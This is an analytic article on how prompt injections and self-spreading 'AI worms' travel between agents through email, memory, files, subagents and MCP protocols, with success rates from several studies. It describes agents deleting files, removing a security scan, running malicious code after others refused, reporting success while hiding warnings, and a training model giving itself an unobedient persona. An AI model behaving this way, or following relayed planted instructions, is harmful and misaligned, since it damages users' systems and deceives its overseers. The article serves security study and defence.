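In the email case, a user asked an agent to answer a message and arrange a training session. The message asked for a reply in Spanish that quoted the original in full. The agent replied in Spanish and included the full quote, so the next reader received the same requests. Neither request was harmful, and people often quote emails, so this form of copying is hard to tell apart from normal behaviour.

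The attacks placed in files did more damage. One agent, told to build a spreadsheet from a dataset that contained a fake system warning, deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. Another read a note faked to look like a saved summary of earlier work and removed a security scan from a build script, the file that tells a computer how to assemble a program.

In the Slack case, the attacker split the instructions across several messages. Antipov (2026) describes in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* how the first message sent the agent to other data, where it found more of the instructions and gradually moved away from the user's task. The agent finally messaged people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection. A filter that checks messages one at a time might not flag any of them.

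In the email and file cases, the attacker and the victim were both internal research models built on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case, the victim was GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex coding framework, found the attack.

All of this happened with simulated tools in training and evaluation, and OpenAI observed no effects outside them. Each of its published examples shows one agent reproducing the injection, but none shows a second agent reading that copy and making another. The examples therefore show that newer models can copy an injection once, but don't measure how often it would pass through a whole chain. Cohen and colleagues measured long chains, but with models from 2024. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals and expects future models to resist it better.

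### Storage and delay

When a system stores planted text, the agent that reads it and the agent that acts on it don't have to be running at the same time. Suppose W saves its notes in a shared folder, and S consults the folder a week later while preparing a different brief. By then the attacker may have taken down the forum post. Deleting the post or blocking the forum would not protect the company, because the text is now in its own files.

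Stored text still has to get back into an agent's context. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a study of how prompt injections grew into multistep attacks, separates persistence that depends on RAG from persistence that does not. Morris-II depends on RAG, so it returns only when the attacker's email is similar enough to the current task to be retrieved. If the software loads an assistant's permanent memory into every conversation, an entry in that memory returns whatever the task is.

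The study puts ZombieAgent in the group that doesn't depend on RAG. It worked through ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email or file could get ChatGPT to store a malicious command in its memory, or to use the inbox to spread the attack. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware discovered the flaw and that OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025.

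Lee and Tiwari tested memory more directly in a simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, one of which started out infected. The agents talked in random pairs. Each had its own memory and recalled three entries at a time, chosen by relevance, by how recently it had last recalled them, and by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned.

Whether the infected text spread depended on its importance score. An ordinary version scored 1.94 on average, so agents recalled other memories instead, and it stopped spreading after three turns. A version that also influenced the scoring model scored 10. Each recall then reset the entry's age, which made the next recall more likely. This version infected all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average and all 20 in the next-smallest by turn 6.3. Growth was nearly exponential at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

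The scoring model was supposed to keep unimportant text out of the agents' contexts, but it read the attacker's text to score it, so it was open to the same attack. A summariser that chooses what goes into long-term memory has the same weakness. Rules based only on an entry's age or source would avoid it, but they wouldn't account for how useful the entry is.

Documents can also store adversarial instructions. Håkon Måløy found that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, could treat hidden instructions in a source document as part of the user's request and copy them into the document it was drafting (Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). The new document then carried the instructions into other people's work, even when the attacker's original was absent. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but no fix yet covered the whole class of attack.

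Adversarial content spreads particularly well through files that agents routinely read. Antipov mentions a test in which malicious instructions in a project's working files, such as its README, could lead 10 of 11 popular AI agents towards running dangerous commands in at least some scenarios. Programmers constantly copy and share these files, so an agent that writes to one may reach agents that have no direct link to its own system.

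Research on agent worms in 2026 extended this to configuration files and group messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) covers worms that cross between agent platforms and defences against stored text that later re-enters an agent's context. It builds on earlier work, including *ClawWorm* by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, on attacks that propagate themselves across agent ecosystems. An attack placed in a configuration file can survive a restart because an agent typically loads the file every time it starts. If the attack also posts a group message, it can then reach several new agents at once, because every agent that reads the channel receives the post.

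### What rewriting does to the content

Many intermediate agents rewrite what they read. Some condense long notes, some turn briefs into plans, and others convert web pages into tables or tables into reports. How much planted text survives this rewriting depends partly on whether it needs its exact wording to work.

Self-copying text can fail when an intermediate agent summarises it. If the summary keeps the harmful request but drops the instruction to repeat it, the next agent may act on the request but has no instruction to pass it on. If the summary keeps only the instruction to repeat, the text spreads without doing its intended damage. Cohen and colleagues counted a copy as successful only if it matched the attacker's text character for character. They note that altered copies may still work, so their rates are a lower bound.

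The small loss along Liang and colleagues' seven-agent chain suggests that a message's meaning lasts longer than its wording. A false statement can therefore survive several rounds of paraphrasing as long as each agent treats it as relevant.

Some details survive because rewording them would make them useless. Suppose the forum post says that a new version fixes a serious fault and gives a false download address. S can reword the recommendation, but it has to copy the address exactly. The same is true of version numbers, file names and commands. A summariser that reliably drops strange orders may still pass on a false address, because the address looks like the information it was asked to find.

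Paraphrasing can also change who appears to be speaking. A forum user's suggestion to install the new version might become "Install the new version" in the brief, with no sign that a stranger proposed it. But rewording can also weaken an attack, as it did in Ye and colleagues' test with forged reasoning. Whether S's rewriting helps the attacker will depend on whether it makes the text sound more like the messages P usually obeys.

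An agent can also pass content to its own later steps through a summary. In compaction, an agent that is running out of room in its context replaces the earlier contents with a summary and continues from there. The fake session note in OpenAI's build-script case imitated such a summary.

Unwanted text can enter a compaction summary without an attacker. Willison (2026) describes another OpenAI report, in which a model in training finished summarising its work, then added instructions giving itself a new persona, free of obedience to companies or governments. The model went back to its task without mentioning the persona, which was missing from a later summary, and OpenAI saw no difference in behaviour. OpenAI observed this extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced the final model. The added instructions had nothing to do with the task, and a planted sentence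 about the task would have a better chance of staying.

Converting content to another format keeps only what the new format can represent. Converting a web page to plain text removes colours and font sizes, so white text on a white background becomes ordinary text in W's notes. A person reading the notes could now notice it, but the next agent receives it like any other sentence. Similarly, an agent that transcribes an image turns the words in it into text that any later agent can process.

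Converting content to a narrow format removes much more. If S's brief had fields only for a product's name, its version number and the urgency of the update, it could not include a sentence from the forum, but it could still include a false version number or urgency rating. Adding a free-text field for comments would let the sentence through again.

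## Why the target agent trusts relayed content

The web reader W has good reason to doubt a forum post recommending a software update, because it comes from a stranger. If the summariser S and the planner P pass the recommendation on, its apparent source changes at every hop, even though the wording may barely change. The executor E receives it as a task from P, and E's job is to carry out P's tasks.

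### How text loses its apparent origin

| Hop | Reader | How the recommendation arrives | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | A post on a public forum | An unknown user |
| 2 | S | A line in W's research notes | W |
| 3 | P | A finding in the brief | S |
| 4 | E | A task in the plan | P |

At hop 1, W's context includes the forum's address, the user's name and perhaps a reply warning that the post is wrong. S receives only what W wrote, P receives only what S kept, and E receives an instruction to install something. A more careful model in E's place would do little better, because the information it needs isn't in its context. So the agent with the most dangerous tools has the least evidence about where its instructions came from, unless the system attaches an origin label that survives each transfer.

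The text's role also changes. W receives the post as tool output, which developers train models to give little authority. E receives a message from a planner. Ye and colleagues found that models often rely on a text's style when it conflicts with the surrounding tag. At hop 4 the style and tag agree because P wrote the message in the style of a planner, and E identifies the speaker correctly.

Relaying can also make one source look like several. If the reviewer R approves the brief, P has a recommendation from S and an endorsement from R, but both rest on the same forum post. R's approval is independent evidence only if R checked the claim somewhere else, such as on the software maker's own site.

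E can't simply distrust the other agents. If it treated P's messages the way W should treat web pages, as material to report on but never act on, it would never run a command. The company wants E to obey P, and the attacker benefits from that obedience.

### The confused deputy problem

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected system folder so that it could record statistics about its use there. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

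Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for other people while holding authority of its own. It served both the company and the user, but it could not specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Under that scheme, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user had one for the billing records.

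In the company's system, P has authority over E, but the forum user does not. When P turns the user's post into a task for E, it uses that authority for the user's benefit. E then does the same with its right to run commands on the servers. Both permission checks succeed because P may assign tasks to E and E may run commands, but neither check covers who originally wanted the command run.

Capabilities are harder to apply here than in the compiler case. The compiler received the file name in a specific place, so its designers could have required a token with it. P reads a brief that may mix the stranger's recommendation with S's own remarks in a single sentence, and it composes a new task from both. This makes it unclear whose authority the task should carry.

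### Attacks disguised as error reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this weakness in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They distinguish the data that agents produce from the metadata that coordinates them, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent acts next. If an attacker plants a convincing error message, the orchestrator may call an agent that the user's task doesn't require.

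In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file. The file contains a fake error message, according to which the contents can be viewed only by running the file as a program. The reading agent reports the error to the orchestrator, so the attacker's request arrives as another agent's report of a technical problem. The orchestrator, looking for another way to complete the task, tells the code-running agent to run the file.

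The researchers tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a record of the task, Selector uses a similar orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. In the main web test, a page led the system to download a file, which then led it to run the attacker's program. The program would have given an outsider remote control of the computer, but the researchers had modified the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop.

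These are the shares of trials in which each system tried to run the program:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

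Each percentage comes from 60 trials, ten for each combination of three kinds of fake error and two wordings of the user's request. With Magentic-One and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack succeeded slightly more often than the system managed to open a harmless page.

The range of 58 to 90% for GPT-4o applies only to this version of the attack. When a single page contained both the fake error and the program, GPT-4o's rates in AutoGen were 27 to 37%. Rates were similar, at 25 to 37%, for a screenshot of the attack page, which had no text for software to extract.

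Triedman and colleagues also asked the systems directly to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the code. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% and ran it 6% of the time. The two Gemini models never refused and ran the code in 37% and 41% of trials, so their results are weaker evidence about relaying. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection had success rates of 0 to 1% wherever the researchers tried them.

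The paper concludes from this contrast that the attack is distinct from indirect prompt injection and works on agents that resist it. The conclusion depends on three templates written to override a model's instructions. A fake error report is also planted text, and a model that ignores crude commands may still treat it as fact. The results show that resistance to known injections doesn't carry over to content that resembles ordinary work. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones might recognise this disguise.

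### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

In several of these experiments, an agent recognised the danger, but the system still ran the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some and labelled it a dangerous example that nobody should run, but the code-running agent ran it.

In one Crew AI run, the system reasoned that running the attacker's file could be unsafe, so it made a dummy file and read that instead. It then returned to the original file and ran it because the dummy was not what the user had asked for. In other Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and put warnings in the code. But it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code. The warnings were lost in relaying, just as the origin of a web page is.

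An agent's refusal covers only its own part of the work. An orchestrator can treat that refusal like any other failed step and try to recover from it, which is part of its job. If it can try three agents in turn, and each independently refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, at least one will comply in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). Refusals by agents running the same model are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. But the agents' different instructions and tools can still lead them to different decisions, as they did in the AutoGen run.

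The necessary information can also be split between agents. In the company's system, W has the information that a stranger wrote the recommendation, but not that anyone will install the software. E has the instruction to install it, but no record of who recommended it. Each agent can act sensibly on the information it has and still miss that a stranger's recommendation is leading to a command on a live server. Testing W and E separately would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when one agent's output becomes the other's input.

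A more capable orchestrator can make attacks more likely to succeed. Triedman and colleagues tested a multi-step attack that steals a user's personal data through Crew AI. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the orchestrator raised the success rate in all four comparisons, in one case from 42% to 65%. For attacks that only ran the malicious program, the rate rose in three of four comparisons. An orchestrator's persistence is useful for legitimate tasks, so a company would not want to remove it altogether. The company could instead limit which agents may act after one another.

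An attack can succeed even when the user's request doesn't involve the malicious file. In another AutoGen run, the user asked for a description of a harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder without being asked, found one of the researchers' malicious files and ran it.

### What a new subagent inherits

The agents discussed so far existed before the attack. Many frameworks also let an agent create a subagent for part of its task, and the new agent starts with whatever its parent gives it. In the model from *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a parent can give its child all of its memory, a selected part of it, or none.

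They write m(a) for the memory available to parent a, m(b) for the memory available to its child b, and σ(a, b) for the part that the parent selects. A framework isolates memory correctly if

- m(b) ⊆ m(a) under full inheritance
- m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) under partial inheritance
- m(b) = ∅ if the child inherits nothing

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A parallel rule for tools limits a child to the resources its role allows.

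Suppose P creates a subagent to check whether an update is compatible with the servers, and P's memory contains the false download address from the forum. Under full inheritance, the subagent starts with the address among its background facts. Because the address didn't arrive in a message, the subagent has no occasion to question it. The framework still followed the rule, because the address was in P's memory. The rule prevents a child from getting more than its parent intended, but it doesn't make the parent's memory trustworthy.

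Partial inheritance helps if the inherited context omits the address. A subagent that inherits nothing still needs a task description from P, and that description may contain the address.

Cai and colleagues found four kinds of flaw in a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework:

- Children inherited memory without restriction, so one compromised agent could contaminate those it created.
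- The framework did not limit children to the tools and services that their roles required.
- A child's memory could diverge from its parent's after creation. If P learned that the address was false and corrected its own memory, an existing subagent could continue with the old version.
- A subagent could stop a sibling, although only a parent or the main agent should have that power. A contaminated subagent might therefore shut down one that was checking its work.

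The researchers built a working attack for each flaw and reproduced the results with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the flaws lie in the framework rather than in any one model. The attacks started with one agent already compromised, so they show how far a compromise can spread but not how often planted text would cause one.

How long an agent runs affects the risk. An agent that keeps a conversation going for weeks can accumulate planted text over many exchanges. A short-lived subagent retains nothing from its work after it finishes, but if the framework builds it from contaminated standing instructions, every new copy starts out compromised.

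### Instructions that cross between protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets agents use tools and data sources, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. An attacker could therefore enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between them to reach capabilities available only through the other.

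Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, set out the steps in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026):

1. An agent that uses MCP processes content containing an injected instruction.
2. The instruction causes the agent to call a tool that contacts an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust.
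4. The second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The third step is the confused deputy problem again. Mohiuddin's June 2026 Internet-Draft describes the sequence in general terms and calls it an area for further analysis. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards, and they are valid for at most six months.

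In October, Mohiuddin published an update on flaws he had reported in working systems. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). An MCP server is the program that carries out an agent's tool calls. These servers accepted all or part of an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Someone who influenced the agent could therefore use the server to reach internal systems closed to outsiders. Mohiuddin also reported unresolved findings in five US federal servers.

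The flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published a notice about it, *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), on 31 July, before the October coverage. According to the notice, a malicious prompt hidden in data could trigger the flaw, so an attacker would not need direct access to the server. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0 by checking the IP addresses behind each request against lists of allowed and blocked ranges.

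The security company Rapid7 had a different and much less serious flaw, rated 2.7, in its Bulk Export server. An attacker could insert data into a database query that the server sent, as Antipov (2026) explains in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*. Rapid7 fixed the flaw in September.

Such a gap can appear easily, as it did in JPMorgan's server. One of the server's two content-fetching tools checked each site against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

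Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five fixes support that prediction for address checks. But web developers made this mistake long before agents existed, so its recurrence doesn't show that trust between agents caused it. The fixes also don't change the delegation step. Google's server now rejects forbidden addresses no matter who requests them, but this wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a contaminated task from another agent.

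Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He is right about how the attack starts, since Mohiuddin's sequence begins with an injected instruction, and Lee and Tiwari had already shown injections passing between agents in 2024. The term "protocol pivoting" is useful mainly for the later steps, where each system may correctly enforce its own rules and still accept a request that began in another system. The US National Security Agency had listed implicit trust among the risks of MCP systems in May, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

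The choice of name affects what a company fixes. A company that sees only prompt injection may concentrate on making W harder to mislead. But the servers in these cases also needed to check requests from agents they trusted, because any of those agents might be misled.

### Whether agents trust each other more than users

GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked it to, but did so in most trials of the main web attack. This might be because models obey other agents more readily than they obey people, but the two requests also differed in wording. The user asked openly for something harmful, while the relayed request looked like a step towards opening a file. GPT-4o might also have run the code if a user had pasted the same fake error into the conversation.

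A cleaner test would give a model identical requests and change only the stated sender. Lee and Tiwari's tagging defence comes close to this, and on its own it made little difference. If the models had treated agents and users very differently, naming the sender should have had a larger effect. The models may have responded mostly to whether the message looked like part of the task, and only a little to who sent it.

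Direct pressure from other agents can backfire. In an October 2026 experiment by the security company Check Point, agents broke rules less often when teammates directly urged them to, and more often when they saw teammates change course. An open appeal to break a rule may alert a model to the conflict, while a teammate's change of course suggests that the situation has changed.

If planted content works similarly, a message urging E to ignore its rules would be less dangerous than a plan in which the other agents already appear to have accepted the new version. Triedman and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The old templates, which told agents to abandon their instructions, almost always failed, while the fake error gave agents an apparent reason to continue with the user's task. A company that tests E only with blatant commands from P could therefore overestimate how well E resists relayed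 content.

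## How the chance of delivery changes with the number of hops

Planted text has to survive every transfer between the attacker's page and the executor E. Hop survival, S(h), is the probability that the text reaches at least hop h. In the company's system, S(1) is the chance that the web reader W takes in the text, and S(4) is the chance that the text reaches E.

### A simple model

To reach hop 4, the text must reach hop 3 and then survive one more transfer. The same reasoning applies to each earlier hop, so

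S(4) = S(1) × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₂ is the chance that text which has reached hop 1 goes on to hop 2, and so on. This equation always holds. The simple model adds the assumption that every further hop has the same chance of survival, p:

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h − 1)

Suppose S(1) is 0.8 and p is 0.7. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through, which is 1 − (1 − S(h))¹⁰.

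| Hop | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Over 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.56 | Over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

These are chances of delivery, so the attack success rates would be lower unless E obeyed every planted instruction.

The chance of survival halves every log(0.5) / log(p) hops, which is about two hops at p = 0.7, between six and seven at 0.9, and about 34 at 0.98. Small differences in p therefore make a large difference to survival in long chains.

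In practice, p is rarely constant. Suppose p is 0.95 for half of the attacker's pages and 0.45 for the other half. The average is still 0.7, but survival at hop 4 is 0.38 instead of 0.27, because the pages with the lower p disappear early and most of the remaining text has the higher p. Extrapolating from the first two hops would then underestimate the risk at later hops. If instead each agent garbles the text a little more, p falls with distance and the simple model overestimates delivery.

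### Repeated attempts and parallel paths

Adding three hops to the company's chain would cut the chance of delivery per page from 0.27 to 0.09. The attacker could make up for much of this by publishing more pages. For an even chance of at least one delivery, the attacker would need about two pages at hop 4 and about seven at hop 7. Seven forum posts take very little effort to write, while three extra agents would slow down every legitimate task.

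Repeated attempts raise the chance of delivery less if they tend to fail for the same reason. For example, if the summariser S always ignores advice from forums, ten forum posts will all fail. In the extreme case, 27% of wordings always get through and the others never do. Ten copies of the same wording would then have a 27% chance that at least one gets through, compared with 96% for ten unrelated wordings. The repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have been correlated in this way.

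Parallel paths raise the chance of delivery, but usually by less than the same number of separate attempts. Suppose the attacker publishes a page for W and also emails the mail reader M. Each text has a 0.56 chance of reaching S, so the chance that at least one arrives is 0.81. Both then depend on the same two transfers, from S to the planner P and from P to E. The overall chance of delivery is 0.81 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.40, whereas two independent attempts would give 0.47.

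If all the planted text ends up in a single brief, the chance of delivery cannot exceed 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, however many pages the attacker publishes. This limit does not apply if W reads ten pages on ten different days and each page leads to a new brief. The extra route through the reviewer R helps the attacker only slightly. Even if R gave the text an independent second chance of reaching P, the total chance of delivery would rise from 0.27 to 0.33.

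Li and colleagues measured something similar when they corrupted several channels at once in their customer service task. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time on two randomly chosen channels and 50% of the time on five. If the channels had acted independently, a 35% rate for two would imply about 66% for five. Attacks on the two channels that their method ranked as most critical succeeded 48% of the time, almost as often as attacks on five random ones.

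### Assistants connected only by files

The most detailed measurements of how often content survives successive hops come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026). The researchers simulated 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 people exchanging files such as reports, calendars and code over 10 to 20 time steps. Each person had an AI assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not message each other. For example, one assistant might read a report and later draft a handover document that a colleague's assistant would read.

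The attack began with one contaminated file. An assistant that read the file might store the attacker's goal in memory and write it into an unrelated document days later. If another assistant read that document and stored the goal, the attack had reached hop 2. The researchers counted an assistant as infected if its memory held the goal.

For each of four models, an AI agent guided by people searched for an effective attack text on 12 practice workflows. The researchers then kept the text unchanged and tested it with new goals on the 36 test workflows, running each workflow twice. Most goals were harmless, such as recording a false preference for a soft drink. The last column below gives p, corrected for runs that ended early.

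| Model | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

All four models were easy to infect at the first hop, but they differed widely in how far the attack went after that. The simple model fits GPT-5.6 Luna fairly well. It predicts a 0.29 chance of delivery at hop 4, and the researchers observed 0.24.

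These figures need care when applied to a system like the company's, because S(h) here records the furthest hop the attack reached anywhere in the workflow. An infected assistant could write several files, each with several readers, and the chain continued if any reader became infected. E, by contrast, is one specific agent at the end of a few paths.

The study's other measurements allow a rough estimate of p for one file with one reader. GPT-5.6 Luna reproduced the goal in roughly four out of ten new files, and clean assistants running it adopted the goal in 69% of cases when they read a contaminated file. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.3 per transfer, much less than 0.71. With p at 0.3, the chance of reaching hop 4 would be about 2% on a single path, or 20% over ten independent attempts. The company's agents might pass content on more often, since that is their job, while the assistants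 had to insert the goal into documents about something else.

Infected assistants almost always kept the goal in memory for as long as the researchers tracked them, up to 15 time steps. Most losses happened when the assistants left the goal out of new files they wrote.

### Correcting for runs that end early

A chain can stop because an agent drops the text or because the simulation ends. Counting both as failures would make the attack look weaker than it is. The study therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, where the same problem arises when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

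The researchers treated a run as cut off if every assistant was infected, or if it ended within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. In 90% of cases, the next hop followed within three steps, so a longer silence suggested that the chain had really stopped. They then estimated p as

p = continuations / (continuations + observed stops)

Suppose one chain reaches hop 4 just before its run ends, and another reaches hop 2 and stops with plenty of time left. The first contributes three continuations and no stop, and the second contributes one continuation and one stop. The estimate is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Counting the end of the first chain as a stop too would give 4 / 6, or 0.67.

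After the correction, an estimated 73% of GPT-OSS-120B chains and 85% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro chains were still active at hop 7. The DeepSeek estimate depends heavily on the correction because 65 of its 69 runs were cut off, so its p of 0.98 is based on only four observed stops. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Luna is more reliable because many of its chains stopped with time remaining.

Larger simulations, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three contaminated files at the start, allowed longer chains. The longest had eight hops. The attack reached 60 to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 to 97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90 to 100% with the other two models.

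Those percentages are better for comparing models than for predicting outbreaks. Each model ran only once on each of three workflows, and the researchers arranged the file exchanges so that an outbreak would neither die out nor trivially reach every assistant. Every assistant could receive the attack through at least two independent files, and most were within three hops of a starting file.

### Why restoring the content stops it from fading

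The main attack in the study used an online service run by the attacker. The planted text caused infected assistants to send each new file to this service, which returned the file with a complete copy of the attack text.

Without such help, every omission carries over into later copies. If each copy kept 80% of the necessary instructions from the one before, the fourth would have about 41% of them (0.8⁴), and the next assistant would be less likely to follow what was left. With the service, the assistant at hop 7 reads the same text as the one at hop 2.

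Restoration keeps p steady, but S(h) still falls with each hop whenever p is below 1. An assistant may store the goal but not use the service, or it may leave the goal out of its draft. The researchers stress that the assistants did most of the copying themselves. The assistants added the goal and its spreading instructions to the new file from memory, before the service added its complete version.

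The researchers also tested a version without the service, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This test used 30 workflows and a stricter measure, which counted an assistant as infected only if it retained both the goal and the instructions for spreading it. S(1) was 0.38, S(2) was 0.30, S(3) was 0.12 and S(4) was 0.05. After the correction for early endings, p was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.85.

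Most of the loss occurred because assistants left the text out altogether. Assistants that had it in memory omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. Of the files that still carried the text, 72 to 80% kept the spreading instructions word for word. The rise in omissions suggests that p falls rather than stays constant, although the figures for the later hops come from only a few files.

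The results show that an attack can travel several hops without the service, but not how much the service adds. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the same p with the service as DeepSeek-V4-Flash had without it, but this doesn't establish that the service makes little difference, because the researchers never tested both versions on the same model. They also searched much less for a good text in the version without the service, and none of the changes they tried improved on the text they started with.

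### Ideas that spread by persuasion

A month earlier, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They studied ideas that spread because one agent persuades another to adopt them and pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. They used a language model to vary each message over successive rounds and kept the versions that spread best.

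The first setting was a team of six agents working on a programming project. One agent started out infected and could only send messages. When it could message all the others, harmless ideas spread widely in every model tested, and harmful ones spread in some models. In a second layout, it could message only one teammate, which could then message the rest. Adoption was much lower because the idea usually went no further than the first recipient.

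This two-hop bottleneck probably reflects how the researchers chose the messages. They selected the messages in the first layout, where the infected agent could reach everyone directly, so a message could score well even if its recipients never repeated it.

The second setting was a chain of short conversations. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the system erased their contexts, leaving only their files. Newly infected agents then talked with new partners. This time the researchers selected messages for their success over two hops. For messages that asked agents to carry out an action, the infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed almost constant.

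How often infected agents passed the message on depended on where they had saved it. Most (88%) put it in a file that the system loads into the agent's instructions every time it starts, and these agents infected their partners in 55% of conversations. Agents that saved the message elsewhere succeeded in only 17%, usually because they never brought it up. The average across both groups is about 50%. Since the first agent succeeded 61% of the time, a single chain of conversations would have about an 8% chance of reaching hop 4 (0.61 × 0.5³).

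An idea can also change as it spreads. In one chain, a message about American technological dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and its hardware, which was still contagious but had lost the original ideology. S(h) therefore depends on what has to survive the chain. An attacker who wants E to run a specific command gains nothing if the message no longer mentions that command when it reaches E.

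Harmful content generally spread less well. When the agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5, no harmful ideology spread in the chain, but messages telling agents to delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script did. A message designed to steal secrets failed on that model but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The same tendency appeared in the file-sharing study, where S(4) fell from 0.24 to 0.08 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0.76 to 0.39 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with goals such as weakening a security control.

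The strongest protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning of self-spreading ideas. It gave near-total immunity, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that could overcome it. In many conversations, the warned agent also extended this protection to its infected partner by persuading it to delete the message.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

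The headline numbers differ partly because they measure different things. In the chain experiments, an average conversation passed the idea on about half the time, compared with a rough estimate of 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna with one file and one reader. The file-sharing attack still reached most assistants because each one wrote many files, and those files stayed in circulation.

How the content spread also mattered. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tried their messages on a copy of a social network for agents, the messages failed to spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and their reposts diluted the content. The researchers got moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding an ordinary computer virus, which wrote a complete copy of the message into each new agent's instructions. Like the attacker's online service, the virus restored the content at every hop. This is better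 evidence for the value of restoration than the file-sharing study, because it comes from the same team and setting.

Search effort explains only part of the difference between models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that finding a text that worked took 4,002 test runs on GPT-5.6 Luna but only 109, costing $1.71 in model calls, on the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. For stronger models, persistence does seem to matter. Luna's success rate stayed near zero for a long stretch before it rose. The researchers stopped their search on the more advanced Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about 20% of runs were reaching a second assistant, compared with only about 10% for Luna after a similar number. An attacker with a bigger budget might have succeeded against Grok 4.6, but nobody has shown that yet.

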